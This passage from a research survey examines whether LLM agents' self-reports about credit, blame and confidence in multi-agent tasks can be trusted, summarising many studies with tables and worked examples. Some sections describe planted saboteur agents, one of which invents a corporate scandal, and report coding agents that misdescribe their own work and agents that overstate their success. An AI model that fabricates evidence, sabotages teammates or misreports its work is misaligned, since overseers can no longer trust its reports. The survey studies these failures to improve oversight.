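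C3's replay-based credit measures an agent only against its own usual standard, so a researcher has to compare one agent's self-ratings with its credit across runs. For example, the researcher could ask the Reasoner to rate its plan after each of 100 problems, then check whether the plans it rated higher also received more credit.

If the questionnaire asks for percentages, the researcher can also check whether each team's claims total more than 100%, as in the studies of people, but the wording of the question matters. Suppose a rescue could not have succeeded without all three of its agents, the engineer, the medic and the transporter. If the researcher asks each agent how much of the success depended on its work, all three can truthfully answer 100%, for a total of 300%.

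Agents' claimed shares can add up to 100% out of habit. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents working in pairs chose the midpoint of a responsibility scale in 74% of trials, and two agents that always claim half will always add up to 100%. Shares can also miss harm, because an ordinary percentage question doesn't allow a negative answer. C's true share in the second vote, for example, was about −17%.

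### Changing a contribution on purpose

The strongest test is to change what an agent contributes and see whether the ratings change accordingly. A researcher could give one randomly chosen agent the decisive fact in half of the runs and an irrelevant fact in the other half. If the ratings reflect contribution, the agent's self-rating and its teammates' ratings of it should both be higher when it had the decisive fact. The researcher doesn't have to calculate an exact value for every agent, because they already know in which runs the chosen agent contributed more.

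*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this test, but it looks at faults instead of contributions. In one of its systems, twelve agents act as a trading firm, and one of them does its job badly in a way that sounds reasonable, for example by inventing a corporate scandal. Afterwards, every agent writes a report that evaluates its own behavior, describes what it noticed about the others and names any suspects. Then each agent votes in private on what caused the failure, and a program combines the votes.

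With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the combined vote identified the fault in 85.3% of runs, while a single outside model that read the whole record identified it in 53.9%. The corresponding figures were 83.3% and 33.3% with GPT-OSS 120B, and 66.7% and 40.2% with GPT-OSS 20B. Much of the benefit for GPT-OSS 20B, the smallest model, came from writing the report, as its teams were right only 37% of the time when they voted straight from the record.

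Much of the agents' advantage over the outside model came from combining twelve votes. With DeepSeek, only 35% of the individual votes were exactly right, well below the outside model's 53.9%, so the advantage is not good evidence that the agents knew something the outsider didn't. A fair control would combine the votes of twelve outside readers, each given one agent's view of the record. The independence of the votes also mattered. When the agents read one another's reports before voting, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two of the models and by about 13 for the third, which adds to the case for questioning agents separately.

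The main results also don't show how often the faulty agent accused itself, which is the part most relevant to self-report. Identifying the faulty agent doesn't measure what the others contributed, because an agent that found the key piece of evidence and an agent that did nothing useful both count as innocent.

Anyone adapting the design to contribution would have to check that the change really altered what the agent contributed. Jiang and colleagues' weak errors often left an agent's role mostly intact, and in that case an unchanged self-rating would be correct. If the researcher instructs an agent to make mistakes, they have to remove that instruction from the record before the agent answers the questionnaire, or the agent can read what it did wrong. Asking teammates to disregard an agent is a weaker change than removing it, since they have already read its messages.

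The transcript also has to show the difference. Suppose an agent receives the decisive fact and passes it on, but the team would have found it in the next document anyway. The agent's leave-one-out contribution is zero, but the transcript doesn't show this. A high self-rating would be wrong by that measure, though any careful reader of the transcript would have made the same mistake.

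## How agents share credit and blame with teammates

An agent has a self-favoring bias if it claims more credit for its team's successes than blame for the team's failures. Researchers can measure this without knowing what anyone contributed, by comparing the agent's answers after good and bad results. But the comparison doesn't test whether the answers are accurate, so an unbiased agent can still be wrong about what it contributed.

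### Credit and blame in pairs

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* tested pairs of agents on a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Nine locations lie in a line, with a predator at the far end. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81 for location 9. The chance of an attack also rises along the line, and players have to learn how fast from experience. An attack deducts 10 points.

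Each agent plays 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, each player privately chooses a location, and both end up at the midpoint of their choices, rounded up. If one chooses 3 and the other chooses 6, they both forage at location 5, where each earns 25 points or loses 10.

After each paired round, the agent learns its partner's choice and the result. It then rates its share of the credit for a win, or of the blame for an attack, as 0 (completely my partner), 0.25, 0.5 (both equally), 0.75 or 1 (completely me). The study used 800 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, with personas that made some more willing to take risks than others.

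The bias is average credit minus average blame. It was 0.081 for people and 0.031 for agents. One step on the scale is 0.25, so the bias was about a third of a step for people and about an eighth for agents.

These figures are weak evidence that agents are fairer than people, because the agents used so little of the scale. They chose the midpoint in 74% of rounds and never chose 1. The average agent used 2.2 of the five levels over its 60 rounds, compared with 4.0 for the average person. An agent that answers 0.5 every time has a bias of zero, but its answers contain no information. An agent that always claims all the credit and accepts all the blame also has a bias of zero, although it ignores its partner.

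Midpoint answers also dilute whatever bias there is. If they were equally common after wins and attacks, the agents' bias in the remaining 26% of rounds would be 0.031/0.26, or about 0.12. (The human figure would need the same correction before anyone compared the two.)

The agents' answers did follow the players' choices to some extent. Half each is a sensible answer when both players choose the same location. For each location that an agent went beyond its partner, its claimed share rose by an average of 0.049 after a win and 0.036 after an attack, compared with 0.042 and 0.066 for people. The ratings therefore give some indication of who took the bigger risk, but the researchers didn't measure how much each player's choice added to the pair's result.

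The researchers also split the ratings by which player had made the bolder choice. Adding the two players' average shares gives only a rough version of the 100% check used in studies of people, because each player counts equally in the averages, no matter how many rounds they spent as the bolder or less bold player.

| Player in the pair | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
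|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Bolder | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.568 |
| Total | 1.125 | 0.919 | 1.090 | 0.998 |

By this check, agents overclaimed credit almost as much as people did. The agents' shares totaled about 109%, and the people's about 113%. They differed mainly on blame. People left about 8% of it unclaimed, mostly because the more cautious player shifted blame onto the bolder one, while the agents' shares added up to almost exactly 100%.

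The design may have encouraged the agents to answer 0.5. Each prompt contained a table of all the earlier rounds, including the agent's own ratings, and a language model that reads a long column of 0.5s is likely to add another. The agents also had to answer without writing reasons first. Repeating the experiment with the earlier ratings hidden, and then with a second model, would show how much of this tendency comes from the prompt and how much is specific to Llama.

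People whose choices gave more weight to their partner's preferences also tended to show less self-favoring bias in their ratings, with a correlation of −0.25. The correlation for agents was −0.15, and it fell to a negligible −0.04 once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers warn against relying on such self-reports to oversee agents, since an agent's account of who was responsible may reveal little about how it makes decisions.

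### Actors and onlookers

In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to explain one's own behavior by circumstances and other people's behavior by their character. Someone who arrives late to a meeting may blame the traffic, while the colleagues who waited think the person is disorganized. In a team of agents, the one that wrote a slow program might blame the server, while the one reviewing it might blame the code.

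Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether language models do this. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures with no definite cause. Half involved a person and an agent, and half involved a planner agent and an executor agent. Each model tested read every record twice, prompted once to act as the agent reflecting on its own work and once to act as an outside auditor. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault in the agent, and an external one, such as vague instructions.

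These are the results for the 100 records with a planner and an executor:

| Model | Blamed circumstances only as actor | Blamed circumstances only as auditor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| QwQ-32B | 25 | 4 | 21 |

Li and colleagues emphasize the first column of figures, but the last is a better measure of the bias. A model may change its answer by chance, but chance changes should go in both directions about equally often, so subtracting the changes in one direction from those in the other should mostly cancel them out. Even after this subtraction, every model blamed circumstances noticeably more often when it was the actor.

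The bias was less consistent in the records involving a person. Each model blamed circumstances as the actor but not in the other role in 5% to 29% of cases, and only two of the six models did so in more than 20%. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 cases. Training may have made it more likely to accept fault when the other party is a user, though Li and colleagues do not establish the reason.

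None of the models had done the work they were judging. The "actor" was a model reading someone else's record with a prompt that called the work its own. The experiment therefore directly tests the labeling problem in non-participant controls, and it shows that telling a model the work is its own can be enough to change its explanation.

Because the failures had no definite cause, the test can't show whether the actor or the auditor was closer to the truth. It measures which explanation a model picks, not what any agent contributed. But the bias could affect both self-reports and peer reports in a questionnaire, because an executor that blames its instructions is also blaming the planner that wrote them.

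The foraging study found only a small self-favoring bias, perhaps partly because its answer format differed from the one Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues gave their models no middle option, so a model that would have answered "half each" had to pick a side. A questionnaire could include questions with and without a middle option, since an agent that always splits responsibility equally may still favor one side when it has to choose.

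Li and colleagues' remedy required failures with a known cause, so they used two-step tasks. The first step retrieves evidence, and the second uses it to answer a question. The agent in the second step is at fault for a wrong answer if it had all the necessary evidence, but not if any was missing.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to explain each result by writing the first reaction its role suggests, checking that reaction against the evidence, and reaching a conclusion. GPT-5.1 supplied the training examples in pairs, one starting from a defensive actor's reaction and the other from a critical reviewer's, and both had to reach the same conclusion. Further training rewarded the model for using the three-part format, naming the right cause and answering the question correctly.

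On a set of financial questions, the trained model, ReTAS, named the right cause in 71.2% of cases, compared with 54.9% for the best of three larger models. ReTAS blamed circumstances only when it was the actor in 5.4% of cases, while the lowest rate of this bias among the other models was 13.5%. On a set of database questions, ReTAS named the right cause in 61.4% of cases, compared with 55.6% for the best of the other models, but its rate of bias was 10.2%, almost the same as the lowest rate among the others, 10.4%. ReTAS was trained on examples from the same datasets, while the other models only received prompts, so some of its advantage in accuracy may come from familiarity with the tasks.

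Removing the reward for naming the right cause raised the bias from 5.4% to 16.8% on the financial questions and from 10.2% to 27.2% on the database questions, which was worse than with no reward training at all. Rewarding a model for correct answers evidently doesn't teach it to assign blame fairly.

The known-cause design would also work for a team questionnaire. A researcher could withhold a file that one agent needs in half the runs, then ask every agent why the team failed. The answers would show whether the agents can tell a teammate's mistake from a task the teammate could not have completed.

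### Reviews and ratings from teammates

Many companies use 360-degree assessment, in which colleagues, supervisors and sometimes customers review an employee's work. *360°REA* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early version for AI agents. A leader agent divides a task among three to five crew agents. Each crew agent completes its part, then reviews its own work and the work of the others, and the leader reviews everyone. Reviewers judge whether an agent did its part and whether its work helps the others with theirs. The agents use the reviews to revise their work, go through the whole process a second time, and save short lessons for later tasks.

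In one test, teams running on GPT-4 wrote 100 stories that had to include the answers to a set of trivia questions. Gao and colleagues then removed one kind of review at a time:

| Reviews used | Correct answers included |
|---|---|
| All three kinds | 87.0% |
| No self-reviews | 86.2% |
| No leader reviews | 85.1% |
| No peer reviews | 84.8% |

Removing the peer reviews did the most harm, both to the number of answers the teams included and to the scores a language model gave the stories for emotional engagement and insight. But the differences are small. If every story had five questions, as the printed example does, the teams had 500 answers to include. In that case, they included 4 fewer without the self-reviews and 11 fewer without the peer reviews. Gao and colleagues give no margins of error, and another set of stories might produce a different order.

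These results concern the team's success, so they suggest that teammates' comments are useful for revising work, not that the comments are accurate. An unfair criticism can still lead an agent to recheck its work and find a real mistake. The agents also wrote their reviews to improve work in progress, not to judge after the task who contributed what.

*A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* uses its peer-based importance score, discussed earlier as a possible substitute for Shapley values, to choose a team. Its system, DyLAN, first has a large group of candidate agents try the task. It then combines the agents' ratings of one another, working backward from the last round to the first, so an agent can earn credit for an early answer that others built on. The highest-scoring agents form a smaller team, which does the task again.

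Choosing the team this way improved accuracy by up to 25.0% on some subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers fields from elementary mathematics to law. That figure comes from the subject with the largest gain, and it again measures success on the task. The ratings only have to weed out weak candidates on average. A peer report in a post-task questionnaire has to be more reliable, because it must be right about one teammate in one run.

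Peer ratings may also reward agreement. In the earlier example, agents B and C outvoted A with the same wrong answer. Each would see that the other agreed with it, and both might rate A lowest. A would then have the worst peer ratings despite having the highest Shapley value. A researcher can check for this by comparing the peer ratings of correct agents in the majority with those of correct agents in the minority.

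### Asking teammates to disregard an agent

A rating isn't the only thing teammates can provide. They can also answer the task again as if one agent had not been there, which gives the researcher something to check against an answer key. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, use this to estimate leave-one-out contribution. Their method, IntrospecLOO, adds one step to a finished debate:

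1. The agents answer the question separately.
2. They read one another's answers and revise their own, twice.
3. To assess Agent 3, the researcher asks each of the other agents to rethink the question while "disregarding the response from Agent 3" and to give an updated answer.
4. The updated answers go to a majority vote. Agent 3's estimated contribution is the full team's accuracy minus the accuracy of this new vote.

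The agents only have to answer as they would have without Agent 3, which is hard. Despite the method's name, they don't have to report on their own processing or judge Agent 3.

Cui and colleagues compared the method with true removal, in which the remaining agents debate again from scratch. They used teams of three to five agents on school mathematics, MMLU questions and short biographies of computer scientists. The strong agents ran on GPT-3.5 and the weak ones on Baichuan2-7B. Both models are old, and current ones might follow the instruction better.

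The first comparison used teams with one weak agent. Disregarding that agent under IntrospecLOO moved the team's accuracy in the same direction as actually removing it in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, removal lowered accuracy and IntrospecLOO left it unchanged. For a strong agent, the two methods moved accuracy in the same direction in six cases and in opposite directions in three. Removing a strong agent changed accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points, and IntrospecLOO's figure was off by an average of 3.9 points, about three-quarters of the average effect.

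Some individual results explain more than the averages. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Team and task | Agent left out | Full team | True removal | IntrospecLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 strong, 1 weak, mathematics | Strong | 76.1 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| 2 strong, 1 weak, mathematics | Weak | 76.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| 2 strong, 2 weak, MMLU | Strong | 59.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| 1 strong, 3 weak, mathematics | Strong | 56.8 | 32.0 | 46.8 |

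In the team of three, IntrospecLOO estimated the same contribution, −5.0 points, for the strong agent and the weak agent. Actually removing each agent gave contributions of 0.4 points for the strong one and −5.4 for the weak one. IntrospecLOO did very well on the MMLU questions, where losing a strong agent nearly halved the team's accuracy.

In the last row, the only strong agent was worth 24.8 points to its team, but IntrospecLOO's estimate was just 10.0. The three weak agents averaged about 48% correct after debating with the strong agent and 32% when they debated without it. When told to disregard the strong agent after debating with it, they still got 46% right. They had already read its solutions and kept nearly all of the benefit.

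This kind of leak makes a helpful agent look less important than it was. It can also happen indirectly, when a teammate's message repeats the strong agent's reasoning. Deleting the strong agent's messages wouldn't remove those copies. Asking an agent to rethink may itself change its answer, whichever teammate it is told to disregard. Researchers could measure this effect by asking for an updated answer without excluding anyone, then use that answer instead of the original vote as the baseline.

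Cui and colleagues also plotted the differences between the two methods' estimates for individual agents and whole teams. They regard the methods as consistent because the points lie within the "limits of agreement," which are 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average difference. But they calculated the limits from those same differences, so most points would lie inside them even if the methods disagreed badly. The width of the limits is a better measure of how closely the methods agree. The limits run from −7.2 to 9.0 points when a strong agent leaves and from −3.8 to 4.4 when a weak one does.

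The method's main attraction is its cost, which Cui and colleagues count in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. For a team of N agents and a debate of T rounds, assessing one agent takes

new debate: (N − 1) × [Q + R(N − 2)(T − 1) + RT]

IntrospecLOO: (N − 1) × (C + R)

where Q is the length of the question, R the length of a reply and C the length of the instruction to disregard a teammate. Suppose there are five agents and three rounds, with a question of 150 tokens, replies of 200 and an instruction of 40. A new debate then takes 7,800 tokens and IntrospecLOO takes 960, a saving of 88%.

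However, the formulas count each piece of text only once, while a model normally processes the whole conversation again for each reply. With this repeated processing included, the new debate in the same example uses 13,800 tokens and IntrospecLOO uses 10,360, a saving of 25%. The saving in money would be larger with providers that charge less for text a model has recently processed. IntrospecLOO is also faster under either count because it needs only 4 replies instead of 12.

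The extra question is easy to add if a team's agents already answer a questionnaire after each task. It is probably most useful for finding agents that made the team worse, because the answers about those agents best matched the results of actually removing them. A researcher who wants to know how much a strong agent helped should rerun at least a sample of the debates without it.

### Naming a culprit

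Blame during a task has consequences that blame in a questionnaire doesn't. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied blame during a task in teams of four agents playing a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini and had three minutes to make as many soups as they could, chatting as they worked. In most episodes, Player 2 had hidden instructions to behave badly in one of three ways. Chat couldn't change how Player 2 acted, so the others could only recover by working around Player 2.

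The researchers also varied the instructions to the other three players. A weak prompt had them point out bottlenecks and ask the teammate in charge of the affected job to deal with them. A strong prompt had them name the responsible player, describe the problem and order that player to fix it. The researchers used three kitchen layouts and ran 30 episodes of each combination, for a total of 720.

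| Player 2's behavior | Named (weak prompt) | Named and problem described (weak prompt) | Soups, weak prompt | Soups, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | – | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Promises one thing and does another | 90% | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over teammates' jobs | 88% | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Leaves ingredients in inconvenient places | 97% | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The teams named Player 2 in at least 88% of episodes with a bad teammate, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Heo and colleagues counted any request for repair directed at Player 2, even one that only asked for a tomato. The ordinary chat prompt already had the agents address a specific player by name. The researchers also don't report how often the teams named innocent players, or named Player 2 when it was behaving normally.

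The agents were much worse at explaining what was wrong. They named the player who misplaced ingredients more often than either of the other two kinds of bad teammate, but described the problem in the same message in only 31% of episodes. In 64 of 90 episodes they repeated the same request to Player 2 without adding anything. They could see that an ingredient was missing but not that Player 2 had put it in the wrong place several steps earlier.

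A smaller test suggests that agents first suspect whoever is closest to the visible problem. When Heo and colleagues gave the instructions for misplacing ingredients to Player 3 instead of Player 2, the teams took 138 actions to name the culprit, up from 77. The researchers think the early trouble looked like the work of Players 1 and 2, who fetch the ingredients. Player 3 was the culprit in only 15 episodes, but agents could easily make the same mistake when answering a post-task questionnaire.

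The strong prompt hurt teams that had nothing wrong, cutting their output from 8.0 soups to 5.0, a loss of 37.5%. According to the chat logs, the agents treated ordinary delays as a teammate's failure. Each accusation interrupted both the player who made it and the player who had to respond.

The strong prompt's benefits are less certain than the harm it does to normal teams. Elsewhere, the paper gives the weak-prompt averages as 7.4 soups for normal teams, 6.3 for teams whose bad member took over jobs and 4.7 for teams whose bad member misplaced ingredients. Compared with these averages, the strong prompt still reduces normal teams' output by about a third, but its gains for the other two groups shrink to 0.2 and 0.1 soups. The comparison of prompts uses 30 pairs of episodes for each kind of behavior, although the full design has 90, and Heo and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

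This evidence comes from chat during a task, and it covers the team's success and the agents' accusations, but not what each agent contributed. A questionnaire given afterwards can't delay the cooking task, but an agent that mistakes a normal delay for a teammate's failure may well make the same mistake when it assesses the run, especially if the question implies somebody was at fault.

The question "Which teammate was most responsible for the team's problems?" assumes that a teammate was responsible. It is safer to ask first whether any teammate held the team back, and to include "nobody" and "cannot judge" among the answers. Only an agent that answers yes should then have to name the teammate and point to a specific action in the transcript. The researcher should put the same questions to agents on teams that had no bad member and report how often those agents accuse someone.

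The rate of false accusations matters because most teams may have no culprit. Suppose 10 of 100 teams have a bad member, and teammates correctly identify it in 9 of them. If 30% of the other 90 teams accuse an innocent agent, there are 27 false accusations, and only about a quarter of all accusations are right. If the question doesn't allow "nobody" as an answer, all 90 of those teams will accuse someone, and a researcher who removed the accused agents would remove an innocent one about 90% of the time.

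## Whether stated confidence tracks success and contribution

An agent can be confident in its own answer, in the team's success or in its own contribution, and it can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Suppose five agents vote on a question and all five know the answer. One agent is 95% sure of each of three things: its answer is right, the team succeeded, and the team would have failed without it. It is right about its answer and the team's success but wrong about its contribution, because the other four would have won the vote anyway.

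Researchers usually record confidence in answers and in success. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), for example, uses five numbers for a pair of debating agents: each agent's confidence in its answer before and after the debate, and the whole system's confidence in its final answer. None of these is about how much each agent contributed. A correct prediction of success also doesn't show that the rest of an agent's account is accurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent can complete its task and still misdescribe what it observed or what its files contain.

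### Scoring a stated probability

Three measures are standard, and *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives formulas for all of them.

- The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect score is 0, and an agent that always answers 50% gets 0.25.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups runs with similar stated probabilities, usually into ten bins. It takes the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each bin, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more runs.
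- AUROC measures discrimination, meaning whether successes receive higher confidence than failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

In the small set of invented runs below, the team "needed" the agent if it succeeded with the agent but would have failed without it.

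| Run | Stated probability of success | Team succeeded | Team needed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 90% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 90% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 90% | No | No |
| 5 | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 60% | No | No |

The Brier score is (3 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.36)/6, or 0.227. For the ECE, three of the four runs at 90% succeeded, a gap of 15 points, and one of the two at 60% succeeded, a gap of 10 points. The weighted average is (4/6 × 0.15) + (2/6 × 0.10), or 0.133. For the AUROC, the four successes and two failures make eight success-failure pairs. The success has the higher probability in three pairs, the two are equal in four, and the failure is higher in one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (3 + 2)/8, or 0.625.

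An agent that answered 67% every time would have a slightly better Brier score, 0.222, and an ECE of practically zero. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would give every run the same confidence. Researchers who report only calibration could therefore prefer the agent whose answers don't help them tell successful runs from failed ones.

If the agent gives the same six numbers when asked for the probability that the team needed it, the Brier score rises to 0.627 and the ECE to 0.633. The AUROC drops to 0.1, which means the agent ranks its contributions almost backwards. Real agents could easily do this, because they are likely to be surest on easy questions, which their teammates can answer without them.

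A good AUROC for success can be misleading too. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) lists three reasons an agent's confidence at some step might be higher in successful runs: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is nearly over. In recordings from two text-game environments and a shopping simulation, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output, not its stated confidence, reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86. To test whether an agent can judge a particular attempt, researchers have to compare several attempts at the same task, at the same step.

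This arithmetic needs a probability, so it can't be applied directly to a rating from 1 to 5. A 4 could mean 80%, because it is four-fifths of the maximum, or 75%, because it is three-quarters of the way from 1 to 5. If teams with a rating of 4 succeed 78% of the time, the agent is slightly overconfident by the first conversion and slightly underconfident by the second. A researcher can instead measure how often teams with each rating succeeded in one set of runs, then use those rates as the probabilities in another set. But those probabilities already correct for any overconfidence, so they can't be used to detect it.

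A researcher can calculate the AUROC from ratings because it needs only their order, although an agent that nearly always answers 5 will produce mostly ties. Simply reporting the ratings separately for successes and failures is also reasonable. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) does this for people working with coding agents. People rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 after 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) in which they had failed to resolve a hidden defect. Their ratings were similarly high when they had resolved it. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes for resolved defects and 5.8 for unresolved ones.

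### Before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate the probability of success at several points in a coding task. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. A model assessing before the work began could read the problem and the existing code but couldn't run anything. One assessing during the work read the record so far, and one assessing afterwards read the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In one version of this last step, the researchers prompted the model to look for bugs before answering.

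| Model | Tasks solved | Confidence before | Confidence after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

(Some of these averages are the success rate plus the reported excess, so they may be off by a point.)

Every model was far too confident at each of these points. After the task, the Brier scores were 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. Stating each model's average success rate every time would have given better scores of about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. Even the assessors that looked for bugs did worse than this baseline.

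Seeing the finished patch didn't clearly help the assessors tell good work from bad. AUROCs were 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 for GPT, Gemini and Claude before the task, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after it. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that the differences could be chance because there were so few successes, but they suspect that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from how hard the problem is. In one case, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on a setting name that would be hard to find. An assessor that saw the patch found the logic sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

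Claude's average confidence fell steadily during the task, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three-quarters. By then it was below Claude's true success rate. The drop didn't help identify failures, because confidence fell slightly more on tasks Claude went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Confidence was back up to 61% for an assessor that saw only the finished patch and the code. A post-task questionnaire could therefore get pessimistic or optimistic answers from the same model about the same work, depending on which record the model reads.

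The assessor was always a fresh copy of the model that had taken no part in the work, although Kaddour and colleagues describe its answers as agents' estimates of their own success. The answers are closer to the non-participant control than to a self-report, so they can't show whether having done the task would have helped the assessor judge success.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems. They asked each model to estimate its probability of success after every action and again after submitting its solution. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

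The Sonnet models' confidence distinguished tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail increasingly well at first, then less well. It rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, but their confidence on the tasks they would fail slowly caught up. Several of these models distinguished successes from failures much better once they had submitted a solution and had to reflect on it. But only four of all ten models did so significantly better after submission than after their first action.

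So Kaddour and colleagues' assessors lost confidence during the work, while Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet agents gained it. Taking part might make an agent more optimistic. But the models and tasks differed, and Kaddour and colleagues' prompt during the work asked the assessor to consider signs of confusion, which could have produced the doubt by itself. A non-participant control would help separate these explanations. (Muralidharan and colleagues' ratings also fell after the task, but their questions had changed.)

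Feedback helps some models. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine short coding jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and deducting $1 for a failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them, and told it the result of every job it accepted. By the ninth job, every model still predicted success more than half the time, but the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 had become more selective, which raised their profits. The models' decisions generally fit their stated probabilities, so even probabilities that are too high seem connected to what the models do.

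Small models may not give usable confidence ratings at all. Hathidara's untrained agent, which ran on a 7-billion-parameter model, had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58. But in one comparison on the shopping tasks, it gave its confidence in the required format only 8% of the time, and Hathidara counts a missing answer as 50%. Most values in that comparison would therefore have been identical, which almost guarantees a result near chance.

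A model can have information about success that its words don't convey. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained simple classifiers to predict success from the internal activations of three small coding models. On database tasks, the best classifier for each model had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for predictions based on the probabilities the model gave its own words. The classifiers may mostly be detecting which tasks are easy, and they require training on labeled runs. Mammen and colleagues didn't ask the models how confident they were, so the study can't show how much of this information would be missing from their stated confidence.

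### Review by another model

If agents are too generous to their own work, handing the review to another model should help. Kaddour and colleagues tried this with 25 patches in each of four conditions:

| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

The paper concludes that GPT prefers its own patches and that Gemini has the opposite preference. A simpler reading is that both reviewers thought GPT's patches were better, by 23 and 19 points, and that Gemini gave higher ratings overall. After accounting for both tendencies, each model favors its own work by only about 2 points. GPT did solve more of the full set of tasks, so the preference for its patches may be justified. But Gemini gave a rating of 91% to patches from a model that solves 35% of its tasks, which counts against relying on outside review.

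Agreement among reviewers is also weak evidence that they are right. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When told to find bugs in finished patches, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

The bug-finding prompt lowered every model's average confidence, but that alone doesn't show that the models got better at telling which patches work. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction that fits a curve from stated probabilities to actual results, cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while the prompt cut it only to 0.30. Platt scaling can't improve discrimination, because it keeps the patches in the same order. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more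 on failing patches than on passing ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude, but neither difference is statistically significant.

All of these results concern success. Newer models have replaced the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and an agent that solves most of its tasks has less room to be overconfident.

### What debate does to confidence

A debate has one winner, so the two sides' stated chances of winning should add up to 100%. A higher total shows overconfidence, even if no one knows who won. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this test on ten models debating policy motions. Each side gave three speeches and privately stated its chance of winning after each one. They ran 60 debates in each of four setups.

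| Setup | After opening speech | After closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical models | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical models, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Identical models, estimates visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% |

By the end of the debates between different models, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to about 167% on average. Both sides put their chance above 75% in 61.7% of those debates, compared with 32.5% of debates across all four setups. Even models that had just read that their chance was exactly 50% became more confident of winning.

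The timing of the estimates probably accounts for part of the increase. Each model gave its estimate after reading its own latest speech but before reading its opponent's, so it had always seen one more speech from its own side. A well-calibrated debater would allow for the reply still to come. College debaters in an earlier study by other researchers were also overconfident, estimating their chances at 65% on average. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider explicitly why their opponent might win, confidence rose by only about 3 points over the debate.

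The debaters were models from 2024 and 2025, arguing for assigned positions. Prasad and Nguyen also had no reliable record of who won, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The results show that the debaters were overconfident on average, but not whether the more confident side tended to win.

### What happens when agents try to agree

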